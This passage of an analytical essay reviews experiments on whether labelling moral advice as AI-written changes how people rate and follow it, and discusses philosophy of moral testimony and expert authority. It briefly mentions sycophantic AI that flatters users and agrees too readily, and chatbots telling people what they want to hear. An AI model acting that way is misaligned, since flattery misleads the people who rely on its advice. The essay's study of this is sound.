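The share choosing the AI was 19.4 percentage points higher among people who had read the labelled replies than among people who had read only the letters (odds ratio 2.62). In Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke attributed this to people seeing the quality of the AI's advice. That may be part of the reason, but the two groups also answered different questions. People who had read only the letters said whose advice they would want, and people who had read the replies said which was more useful. The published article acknowledges that this difference may explain some of the gap.

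Other results suggest that it does. In the second survey by Howe and colleagues, about 73% of participants thought GPT-4's unlabelled reply was better than the columnist's, but 85% then said they would want a human to answer a dilemma of their own. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same pattern for sympathetic messages.

The researchers could have separated the two explanations by asking all participants whose advice they would want, half before they read the labelled replies and half afterwards. Any difference between the two halves would then come from reading the replies. Knowledge at Wharton goes beyond the data when it says that people trust AI's guidance more as they are exposed to it, because each participant was in only one group and nobody's trust was measured twice.

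A programming error also left out the attention checks that should have followed each letter, so the only check was to write the sum of 3 and 2 as a word. The researchers point out that careless answers would probably have weakened the effects. This is right for the effect of the label, because the two groups being compared had the same amount to read. But the group that saw only the letters had much less to read, so its members may have been more careful. Anyone who skimmed the replies and clicked at random would have chosen GPT-4 half of the time, pushing the labelled group's share up towards 50%. Random clicking can't be the main explanation, though, because about 86% of the labelled group would have had to do it to produce the whole gap.

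For four of the 20 letters, however, people who had read the labelled replies chose the AI less often than people who had read only the letter, by more than chance would explain. These letters were about less emotional matters, such as moving beach gear that someone had left unattended or paying to enter a Confederate historical site. Appiah told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 gave more abstract advice. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards, and with roughly 55 choices per letter in each group, it is only suggestive. If it holds, it supports the idea that people respond to the quality of the advice, since they chose GPT-4 less often where its reply was vague.

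### A premium for the expert or a penalty for the AI

The label could have lowered GPT-4's share of choices in two ways. Readers may give a text extra credit because a human expert wrote it (a premium) or mark a text down because an AI wrote it (a penalty). Either would shift choices towards the human's reply, so we can't tell from the choices which happened.

Ratings can, because each reply gets its own score. Participants who saw the replies also rated how useful each one was, from 1 to 7. The published analysis gives the average for labelled AI advice, 4.895, and three adjustments:

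- add 0.284 for the expert's advice
- add 0.152 if there is no label
- subtract 0.395 if both of these apply

The average for unlabelled expert advice is therefore 4.895 + 0.284 + 0.152 − 0.395 = 4.936. The same method gives the other averages.

| Advice | Labelled | Unlabelled | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appiah's | 5.18 | 4.94 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4's | 4.90 | 5.05 | −0.15 |

(The caption of the published table says that the source is coded the other way round, which would swap the two rows. The table's own row label and the text of the article both show that labelled expert advice scored higher.)

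The label raised the rating of Appiah's reply by 0.24 points and lowered the rating of GPT-4's by 0.15, so Appiah's gain makes up about three-fifths of the total shift of 0.395. The total is statistically significant, but how it divides between the two replies is less certain. The fall for GPT-4 was not significant, and the table gives no separate test of the rise for Appiah. The data are compatible with the label only raising Appiah's rating, and also with it raising his and lowering GPT-4's by equal amounts.

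This distinction matters most when somebody asks a chatbot for advice and reads nothing else. There is no expert's reply to receive a premium, so only a penalty for the AI label could lower the person's opinion of the advice. The best estimate of that penalty is 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. This figure may not apply here, because participants rated the two replies side by side, and seeing an expert's name next to one may have lowered their ratings of the other.

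A penalty for AI suggests that readers suspect something is wrong with its advice, in which case evidence of the advice's quality might reassure them. If there is instead a premium for humans, the human may offer something the AI's text lacks, however good it is. Terwiesch seems to mean this when he says in Knowledge at Wharton that people look for "somebody who has suffered, who has loved, who has experienced life". But readers were also told that the human was an expert, so the premium may be for expertise. Researchers could test this by adding advice from a layperson and labelling it as such.

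The labels in this experiment were also all true. No one read Appiah's reply under an AI label or GPT-4's reply under an expert's name, so we don't know whether readers would have given GPT-4's reply the same credit if they had thought an expert wrote it. A name could also change how people read a particular text. For example, readers may find a reference to Maimonides wise if they think a philosophy professor wrote it, but see it as padding if they think it came from a chatbot.

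### Other evidence on the premium

*A moral Turing test* summarises earlier research on advertisements and similar content in its introduction. People often rated AI content above human content. Telling them the source narrowed the gap without changing their opinion of the AI content, so their opinion of the human content must have risen, which points to a premium for human work.

In the first study in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or both. They rated the advice as more empathetic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) when it was labelled as human than when it was labelled as AI, but the label made no difference to how easy they found it to understand. Advice labelled as coming from both scored about the same as advice labelled as AI alone, which suggests that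 a human's involvement was not enough to raise the ratings. Comparing these three labels can't show whether readers rate advice higher only when no AI is involved, or rate it lower for AI involvement in a way that a human's contribution doesn't offset.

To tell whether labelling lowers ratings of AI or raises ratings of humans, researchers need a group that sees no label. That group is not perfectly neutral, because readers still guess who wrote the text. If they all assume a human wrote it, adding a human label will change little, and the whole effect of labelling will look like a penalty for AI. If they all suspect an AI, the effect will look like an advantage for humans.

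In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked readers of unlabelled messages who had written them. About 39% thought a human had, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With such a mixture, an unlabelled group's ratings should fall between those for the two labels, as a useful baseline should.

People may also object to not being told the source of what they read. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how source labels affect people's ability to spot bad arguments, participants ranked types of source for online comments and put undisclosed sources last, below AI alone. But in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-4's advice scored slightly higher when participants weren't told where it came from. People may dislike undisclosed sources in principle but not think about disclosure while they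 read.

### Labels on advice that changes people's minds

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested whether a source label affects how much advice changes people's own moral judgements, rather than how they rate the advice. Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researchers asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for this and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind.

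A week later, the researchers showed these answers to people in the United States, who then judged one of two dilemmas. They decided whether it was right either to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one (the "switch" version) or to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it (the "bridge" version). The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT, an AI-powered chatbot, had written the advice. For others, they attributed the same words to "a moral advisor" and didn't mention ChatGPT.

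In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the bridge version with 1,269 participants and also tested advice that gave no reasons. This seems to be the experiment that *Justification optional* describes, since both have the same number of participants. The table shows the percentage of participants in each group who thought it right to push the stranger. The last column shows the difference the advice made, in percentage points.

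| Experiment | Named adviser | Advised for pushing | Advised against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Moral adviser | 72 | 17 | 55 |
| 2023 | ChatGPT | 63 | 25 | 38 |
| 2025, with reasons | Moral adviser | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| 2025, with reasons | ChatGPT | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| 2025, no reasons | Moral adviser | 78 | 19 | 59 |
| 2025, no reasons | ChatGPT | 77 | 23 | 54 |

In every row, the majority judgement depended on which advice people had read. Krügel and colleagues conclude that knowing the advice came from a chatbot barely protected people from its influence. In the switch version, the label made no detectable difference (p = 0.622).

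For the bridge version, though, the advice made less difference under ChatGPT's name in all three comparisons. In 2023 the gap was 17 points and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). In 2025 the researchers found no significant differences, but they tested the people who read advice for pushing separately from those who read advice against it. Comparing the two groups would be a more sensitive way to detect a discount, because a label that weakens advice should lower the percentage in the first group and raise it in the second. If we combine the versions with and without reasons, the advice made a difference of about 58 points for the moral adviser and 48 for ChatGPT. A rough test of this gap, based on the published percentages and group sizes, gives a p-value of about 0.04. This test was not part of the registered plan, so it is weak evidence on its own. Together with the 2023 result,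 it suggests that people discounted the chatbot's advice on pushing the stranger, but only by a fraction of its influence.

Both experiments left out anyone who could not say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. In the 2023 experiment, this removed 59% of the 1,851 people recruited. Excluding them does make the comparison fairer in one respect, because a label can affect only people who notice it.

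The label affected what people thought of the adviser. In the 2025 experiment, participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority at an average of 2.28 out of 6, compared with 2.91 for the moral adviser. But those who followed the advice found it more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT, although the words were the same. When the advice included reasons, the plausibility ratings were 4.31 for ChatGPT and 3.79 for the moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice because it offers a way out of an unpleasant dilemma, and then look for a justification. On this account, people can't point to a chatbot's moral authority, so they tell themselves that its advice made sense.

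This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that some people may refuse to follow a chatbot. Those who do follow it would then tend to be the ones its advice convinced, so their average rating would be higher. The difference was much smaller among all participants (3.95 compared with 3.76 for advice with reasons), which fits this explanation.

### Other experiments on influence

Later studies have mostly found that labels have little effect on how much advice influences people. In two studies with 1,925 people, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that advice from ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as advice from an expert. Some decisions were hard to sway with either kind of advice, especially those based on negative emotions.

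Labels also made no difference when the advice was to cheat. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people reported the result of a die roll. Those who read no advice reported an average of 3.98, above the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Those who read AI-written advice encouraging dishonesty reported an average of 4.59 when they did not know its source and 4.61 when they did. Both groups read the same AI text, so if people discounted advice because it came from AI, the labelled group should have cheated less.

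The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is the most precise of these. In 2024, they gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They attributed each argument to an "expert AI model" or a human "policy expert", or left it unlabeled. The arguments moved people's support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Arguments with the AI label moved people 1.04 points less than those with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more). The arguments were almost equally persuasive with the AI label and with no label.

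These figures are consistent with the AI label reducing the arguments' influence by up to about 30%, but not by much more. The human label may have slightly increased their influence, since arguments with that label were slightly more persuasive than unlabeled ones, while those with the AI label were no less persuasive than unlabeled ones. The researchers deliberately chose policies that don't divide people, so the result may not hold for moral questions on which readers have strong views. They also described both the AI and human authors as experts, which may have narrowed the gap between the labels. Among older participants, the AI label reduced the arguments' influence by 3.13 points compared with the human label.

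Warning people about an AI can change their opinion of it without much changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on advice from a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. The 2,610 participants saw either no label, a plain statement that the advice came from an AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the harm this can do. The plain statement had no detectable effect, perhaps because people without a label had already realised that they were dealing with an AI. The two warnings slightly reduced people's moral trust in the AI (d = −0.18 and −0.16) but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

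### Thinking less of advice but following it

The results of Meincke and colleagues and Krügel and colleagues are closer than they first seem. Meincke and colleagues found that the label changed about 7 choices in 100. Krügel and colleagues' 2023 experiment couldn't have detected an effect that small on the bridge dilemma, where even a 17-point shortfall wasn't quite statistically significant. Their description of the results as "almost the same" is therefore compatible with the AI label modestly reducing the advice's influence, and the percentages suggest that it did.

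The experiments also measured different things. Who wrote a piece of advice seems relevant to participants who are comparing it with another, but less so to participants who have to say whether to push a stranger off a bridge, because they are thinking about the stranger. The advice can still affect their judgement by drawing attention to the five lives or to the wrongness of killing, and it may do so even if they think little of its author. In the 2023 experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, which can't have been true of all of them. People who don't realise that advice has influenced them have no reason to discount it because of its source.

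Participants' comments in a military study, *Robots in the moral loop*, illustrate how this can happen. They took advice on an ethical decision from either a robot or a human. Several of those advised by the robot doubted its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some doubted it even when its advice matched their own view. When they followed its advice, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

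In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior*, observers considered selfish people more responsible for their behaviour after following an AI's advice than after following a human's, but punished them equally. People and GPT-4 had written the advice separately, so differences in the texts, as well as the source, may have affected these judgments.

People may also prefer advice without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to charity. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with another volunteer, and the researchers told them truthfully which. Participants rated ChatGPT much higher for trustworthiness (d = 0.92) and quality of advice (d = 0.89). But average donations were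 similar, at £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences in donations was significant.

ChatGPT was rated much higher than the volunteers even when its advice carried its own name. This doesn't necessarily contradict the premium for human experts, because the volunteers were not experts and wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525. The result shows that people can prefer advice labeled as AI when it is much fuller. It doesn't show how large the label's effect was, because nobody saw the same advice under the other label.

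The same difficulty affects a result in the opposite direction. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) reported that players in games about cooperation and sharing preferred human advice to AI advice, would pay more for it, and behaved more generously after receiving it. In the version published in 2026, Babin and Chauhan also found that the human advice appealed more to social norms, while the AI advice focused more on risk and strategy. Players may have been more generous because of the content of the human advice, regardless of who they thought had written it.

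An experiment using the letters to Appiah could connect these findings. Participants would give their own answer to a letter, read one reply with or without its label, then answer again and rate the reply's usefulness. If the label lowered the ratings of GPT-4's replies but people still changed their answers just as often, that would show that the label can affect how useful people say a reply is without affecting its influence on their answers.

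### Labelled sympathy, and labels that people doubt

Labels seem to matter more consistently when a message is meant to comfort someone. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, compared replies by AI and humans that were sometimes labelled truthfully and sometimes falsely. According to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, recipients generally found the AI's replies more supportive, but felt more heard when they believed a human had replied. When every label was true, these effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans. Similarly, when the texts by Appiah and GPT-4 were labelled, people chose each almost equally often, because the label's effect roughly offset the slight advantage of GPT-4's text.

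*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), a larger Hebrew University project by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. Participants rated the same AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. The effect came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling or care. This makes sense, because an expression of sympathy means little unless the sender feels something, whereas a moral argument can be good whoever makes it.

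If the same reason explained the label's effect on ethical advice, the effect should have been larger for letters about emotional matters, such as infidelity. Meincke and colleagues found no letter for which the label's effect stood out, but with so few choices per letter, they could have missed a moderate difference.

In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people also thought less of a message with a human label if they suspected the sender had used AI. Unlike the labels, these suspicions were not randomly assigned, so an unsympathetic message may have caused the suspicion. But if suspicion does reduce the premium, a human label will be worth less as more people use AI to write. Some participants in *Label Over Logic?* doubted the human label because the comments seemed too polished. Doubts were stronger in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, even though participants were told that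 the study involved no deception. Everyone who talked to ChatGPT believed it was an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a human believed it was a human.

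## When discounting a machine's moral judgement is a mistake

An AI label tends to lower people's opinion of moral advice, though usually not by much. When Meincke and colleagues revealed who had written the replies to Appiah's letters, about 7 choices in 100 moved away from GPT-4. A label can give readers useful information as well as trigger prejudice, so the shift doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

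### The same words and the same reasons

Suppose a reply to the letter about the 100-year-old woman says the writer should tell her now that she is about to lose her lifelong home. It argues that she will find out anyway when the movers arrive, and by then will have no time to say goodbye to the place. A reader can assess this argument without knowing who made it, because whether the chance to say goodbye matters more than a few calmer weeks doesn't depend on whether Appiah or GPT-4 wrote the reply. So a reader who finds the argument strong when it is attributed to one of them and weak when it is attributed to the other is responding to something other than the argument.

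Meincke and colleagues conclude that people discount the advice "only because it was generated by AI". If that is a mistake, so is giving an argument extra credit because of who wrote it. Much of the shift in ratings seems to have come from readers scoring Appiah's replies higher once they knew that an expert had written them.

Sometimes, however, the value of a statement as evidence depends on who wrote it. "I have seen families recover from worse" is evidence if it comes from a priest with forty years in a parish, but false if it comes from GPT-4. Meincke and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer in the first person, which makes sentences like this more likely. A reader would be right to give such a sentence less weight after learning that GPT-4 wrote it.

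### What a source can tell the reader

Even an argument without personal claims may rely on facts that the reader can't check from the argument alone. The reply about the old woman might say that sudden moves are dangerous at her age. LLMs sometimes produce fluent but false statements, so an AI label is a good reason to look this claim up. The point about saying goodbye doesn't depend on the medical claim, so the label shouldn't count against it.

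If the whole reply is "Tell her", the reader has only the source to go on. Suppose she is 70% confident that the woman is better off not knowing, and an adviser who is right about such questions 80% of the time says "Tell her". If the adviser errs equally often in both directions, and independently of the reader, her confidence should fall to:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

She should therefore change her mind. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a 0.61 probability that her own view is right, so she should keep it. So it can be rational to follow a verdict from one source and reject the same verdict from another. The calculation treats the verdict as one piece of evidence, much as *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends. The rival view, preemptionism, is that the verdict of a sufficiently reliable AI should replace a person's own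 reasons.

Nobody knows the true percentages for moral advice, but Krügel and colleagues found some relevant evidence. When they asked ChatGPT about sacrificing one person, it sometimes argued in favour and sometimes against. If an adviser's answer depends on when someone asks, a single answer should hardly move anyone. If readers had known how inconsistent ChatGPT was, they would therefore have been justified in discounting its advice much more than they did.

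Knowing the source may also help readers guess what an answer left out. A letter writer can notice when a reply ignores something she said, but not when it misses a consideration that never occurred to her, even if she sees the full argument. Some older LLMs had trouble with Kilov and colleagues' unfamiliar cases, which gives readers some reason to ask what an AI's answer has missed.

An author's interests matter for similar reasons. The companies that build AI want customers to come back and train it partly on what people like, although Meincke and colleagues say that AI lacks "material interests". *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a paper about whether to believe AI systems' reports of their own inner states, argues that every way of training a system taints its testimony. A reader who sees only a verdict can't tell whether it was meant to please her. Seeing the argument lets her judge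 its reasons, but she should still wonder whether the author picked only the ones she would welcome.

People may also use the label to guess how the adviser reasoned. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Jim Everett says that trust depends partly on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses. Someone who rejects utilitarianism and expects AI to be utilitarian has a reason to discount a verdict it gives without an argument. That reason disappears if she can read the argument and it doesn't weigh lives against each other.

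Finally, a reader who knows the source knows who will answer for a bad result. Appiah has a reputation to lose, which gives him a reason to be careful, so his name is some evidence that a verdict he gives without an argument is sound. When the reader can see the argument, accountability has no bearing on whether it is good. Accountability may still affect whether she should act on the argument, because Myers and Everett's participants would blame a person more for following an AI's advice than for following a human's. A reader who expects to defend her decision to her family could find GPT-4's argument better and still have a practical reason to follow Appiah.

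### Taking a moral view on someone's word

Before chatbots offered advice, philosophers were already debating whether adults should take anyone's word on a moral question. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills discussed the much-quoted case of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a usually reliable friend, and believes her when she says that eating meat is wrong. Few people would have minded if Eleanor had asked whether animals feel pain. But Hills argued that adults have strong reasons to think through moral questions themselves, and that refusing to do so is unacceptable.

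On this view, Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes this as a set of abilities, such as explaining the reasons in one's own words and applying them to a similar case. Eleanor can't work out whether she may eat oysters, because nobody told her what was wrong with eating meat. Understanding also affects the moral worth of people's actions. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to is doing the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

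Hills objects to pure moral testimony, a moral claim that comes without reasons, but not to advice that the listener critically assesses. She also accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that understanding is better than knowledge we get from others, but denies that this is a reason to ignore reliable testimony. If Eleanor ignores her friend and thinks no further, she has neither the understanding nor the knowledge.

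Sarah McGrath examined why such cases seem odd in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Deference is pure when the other person has no extra facts and neither person's judgement is impaired, for example by tiredness or a personal stake. One of her examples is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but avoids it because his wife says it is immoral. This seems strange, although it would be normal for him to take her word about which way to drive. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath presented this as a problem for moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. If there are such facts, some people should be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

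In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of a bioethics podcast, McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that the difficulty with moral deference is identifying the experts. She doesn't conclude that it is wrong in principle. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, but to decide which of two philosophers is more reliable about morality, we have to use our own moral judgement. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that moral deference looks suspicious because it amounts to deferring to an equal, which looks suspicious in other subjects too.

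*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that relying on other people's moral judgement is ordinary and often wise. In one example, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They would benefit from a yes, which could bias their judgement, so they ask a friend. Thinking harder might not help, since the same bias could affect that thinking too. *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (Enoch, 2014) also argues for deference, on the ground that people have a duty to reduce their risk of acting wrongly.

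Sliwa thinks the trouble with Eleanor's case is that the question is controversial. Another friend, just as reliable in general, could have told her the opposite. Sliwa compares her to someone who owns a painting that some experts call a real Monet and others call a fake. The owner can't settle the matter by picking one expert.

These arguments give little support to discounting a judgement merely because a machine made it. Hills's objection applies to a bare verdict from anyone, so it can't justify preferring a friend's "Tell her" to ChatGPT's. Sliwa's point about controversy also applies to Appiah, since sensible people disagree about many of his letters. Chatbots usually give reasons too, and a reader who assesses those reasons is doing what Hills recommends. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that leaving moral decisions to AI could weaken our moral faculties, and argues that AI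 can improve us morally only by exposing us to correct and convincing reasoning. But readers benefit only if they engage with the reasoning, and the influence of ChatGPT's bare verdicts suggests that many people would follow advice that came without any.

McGrath's difficulty applies to machines too. People can check an LLM's consistency across thousands of cases, which they can't do with a friend. But an adviser can be consistently wrong, and ratings aren't an independent check, since raters may prefer an answer for its style. Nor can readers assume that an LLM is roughly their equal, as they might with another adult. They are therefore left uncertain how much weight its verdict deserves, but that uncertainty doesn't justify giving it no weight.

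On Sliwa's defence, machines seem to have one advantage, because a chatbot has no stake in the wedding bill. However, a chatbot that flatters its users may tell the couple what they want to hear, which would reinforce their bias. Sliwa also suggests asking an adviser, "What makes you think so?", which helps to show whether a friend has thought the problem through. The question is less useful with a chatbot that can write fluent reasons for either answer, so the couple would learn more by also asking it to argue the other side.

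### Being right without being in charge

Someone can accept a machine's moral judgement and still deny that it should have the power to decide. The philosopher David Estlund made this distinction about people in *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan over giving economists more political power than other voters. Estlund objected, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", meaning that knowing what the law should be doesn't give anyone the right to make it.

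The distinction fits Bigman and Gray's story in which HealthComp decides to operate on Jason and he recovers. His parents could believe that operating was right, and that they would have chosen it themselves, but still object that a computer should not have had the authority to make the decision. They might feel the same about a neighbour who moved their savings to a better account without asking. People could therefore give HealthComp low permissibility ratings and still agree completely with its decision.

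Denying a machine authority can do harm, though. In the version where HealthComp succeeded 95% of the time and Dr. Jones 75%, leaving the decision to the doctor would mean 20 more failures in every 100 operations. Caplan replied to Estlund on Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a better claim to power than "because there are more of us". Estlund had not ruled out legitimate bosses, but he thought expertise could justify authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise.

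HealthComp is more likely to meet this condition than CompNet. Almost everyone wants the child to survive, so people with very different values could accept a 95% success rate as evidence of expertise. They are less likely to agree that CompNet is an expert at weighing a victim's testimony against a prisoner's remorse. Consent could also give HealthComp authority without general agreement, because an adult patient can choose to let it decide. Jason was a child and his parents could not be reached, so nobody had given HealthComp that permission.

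*Authority and Expertise* adds that obeying an expert helps only if the expert's directions are easier to follow than the underlying reasons are to judge. "Operate now" meets this condition, but "treat the prisoner fairly" doesn't, because the person following it would still have to work out what was fair.

It would also be a mistake to conclude from a machine's lack of authority that its judgement is wrong. A doctor who ignored HealthComp's advice because computers shouldn't make the decision would be throwing away evidence about the patient. Objecting to machines being in charge doesn't justify discounting advice labelled as a machine's either, since neither GPT-4 nor Appiah had any power over the people who wrote the letters.

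### Whether to tell readers the source

Labelling advice as AI-generated can make people less likely to accept it, so an organisation that believes its AI gives good advice has a motive to hide the source. Meincke and colleagues describe a conflict between the benefits of the advice and people's expectations of transparency and informed consent. They suggest that organisations could show AI recommendations alongside those of human experts and reveal the sources after people have considered the arguments, but warn that this raises difficult questions about manipulation.

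Delaying disclosure of the source is easier to defend than avoiding it altogether. A reader could assess the argument first, then learn the source and check any claims she had taken on trust. Teachers mark exams without names for a similar reason, so that knowing whose work it is doesn't influence their judgement. Delaying disclosure requires telling the reader at the start that the source will come later, and revealing it before she acts. It would be pointless for a verdict given without reasons, because she would have no argument to assess.

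Even then, late disclosure may not undo the advice's influence. Eyal Aharoni said in a 2025 talk that people tend to underestimate how much AI influences them, according to the summary in *Pandora's Bots?* by the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich.

In the experiment with Appiah's letters, readers who chose his reply over GPT-4's lost little, so permanently hiding the source would have helped them little. Hiding it could help more where the alternative is poor advice or none. Meincke and colleagues point out that newspaper columns can answer only a few people, but someone who turns to a chatbot for that reason already knows the advice comes from an AI. The dilemma of whether to hide the source arises mainly when an organisation gives AI-written advice to people who didn't ask for it, such as patients reading a hospital leaflet.

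Readers may also want to know the source for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. A woman who writes to a columnist about her marriage may want another person to have thought about her problem. If an AI answers under a human name, the false name deceives her about this, even if the advice is sound.

A more informative label could address some of the reasonable grounds for discounting by stating that a doctor had checked the medical claims, or that the model gave the same answer in nineteen of twenty attempts. This might not make the advice more popular, since adding a mention of a human to the AI label did not help in the study of medical advice, but readers would know which claims they still needed to check.
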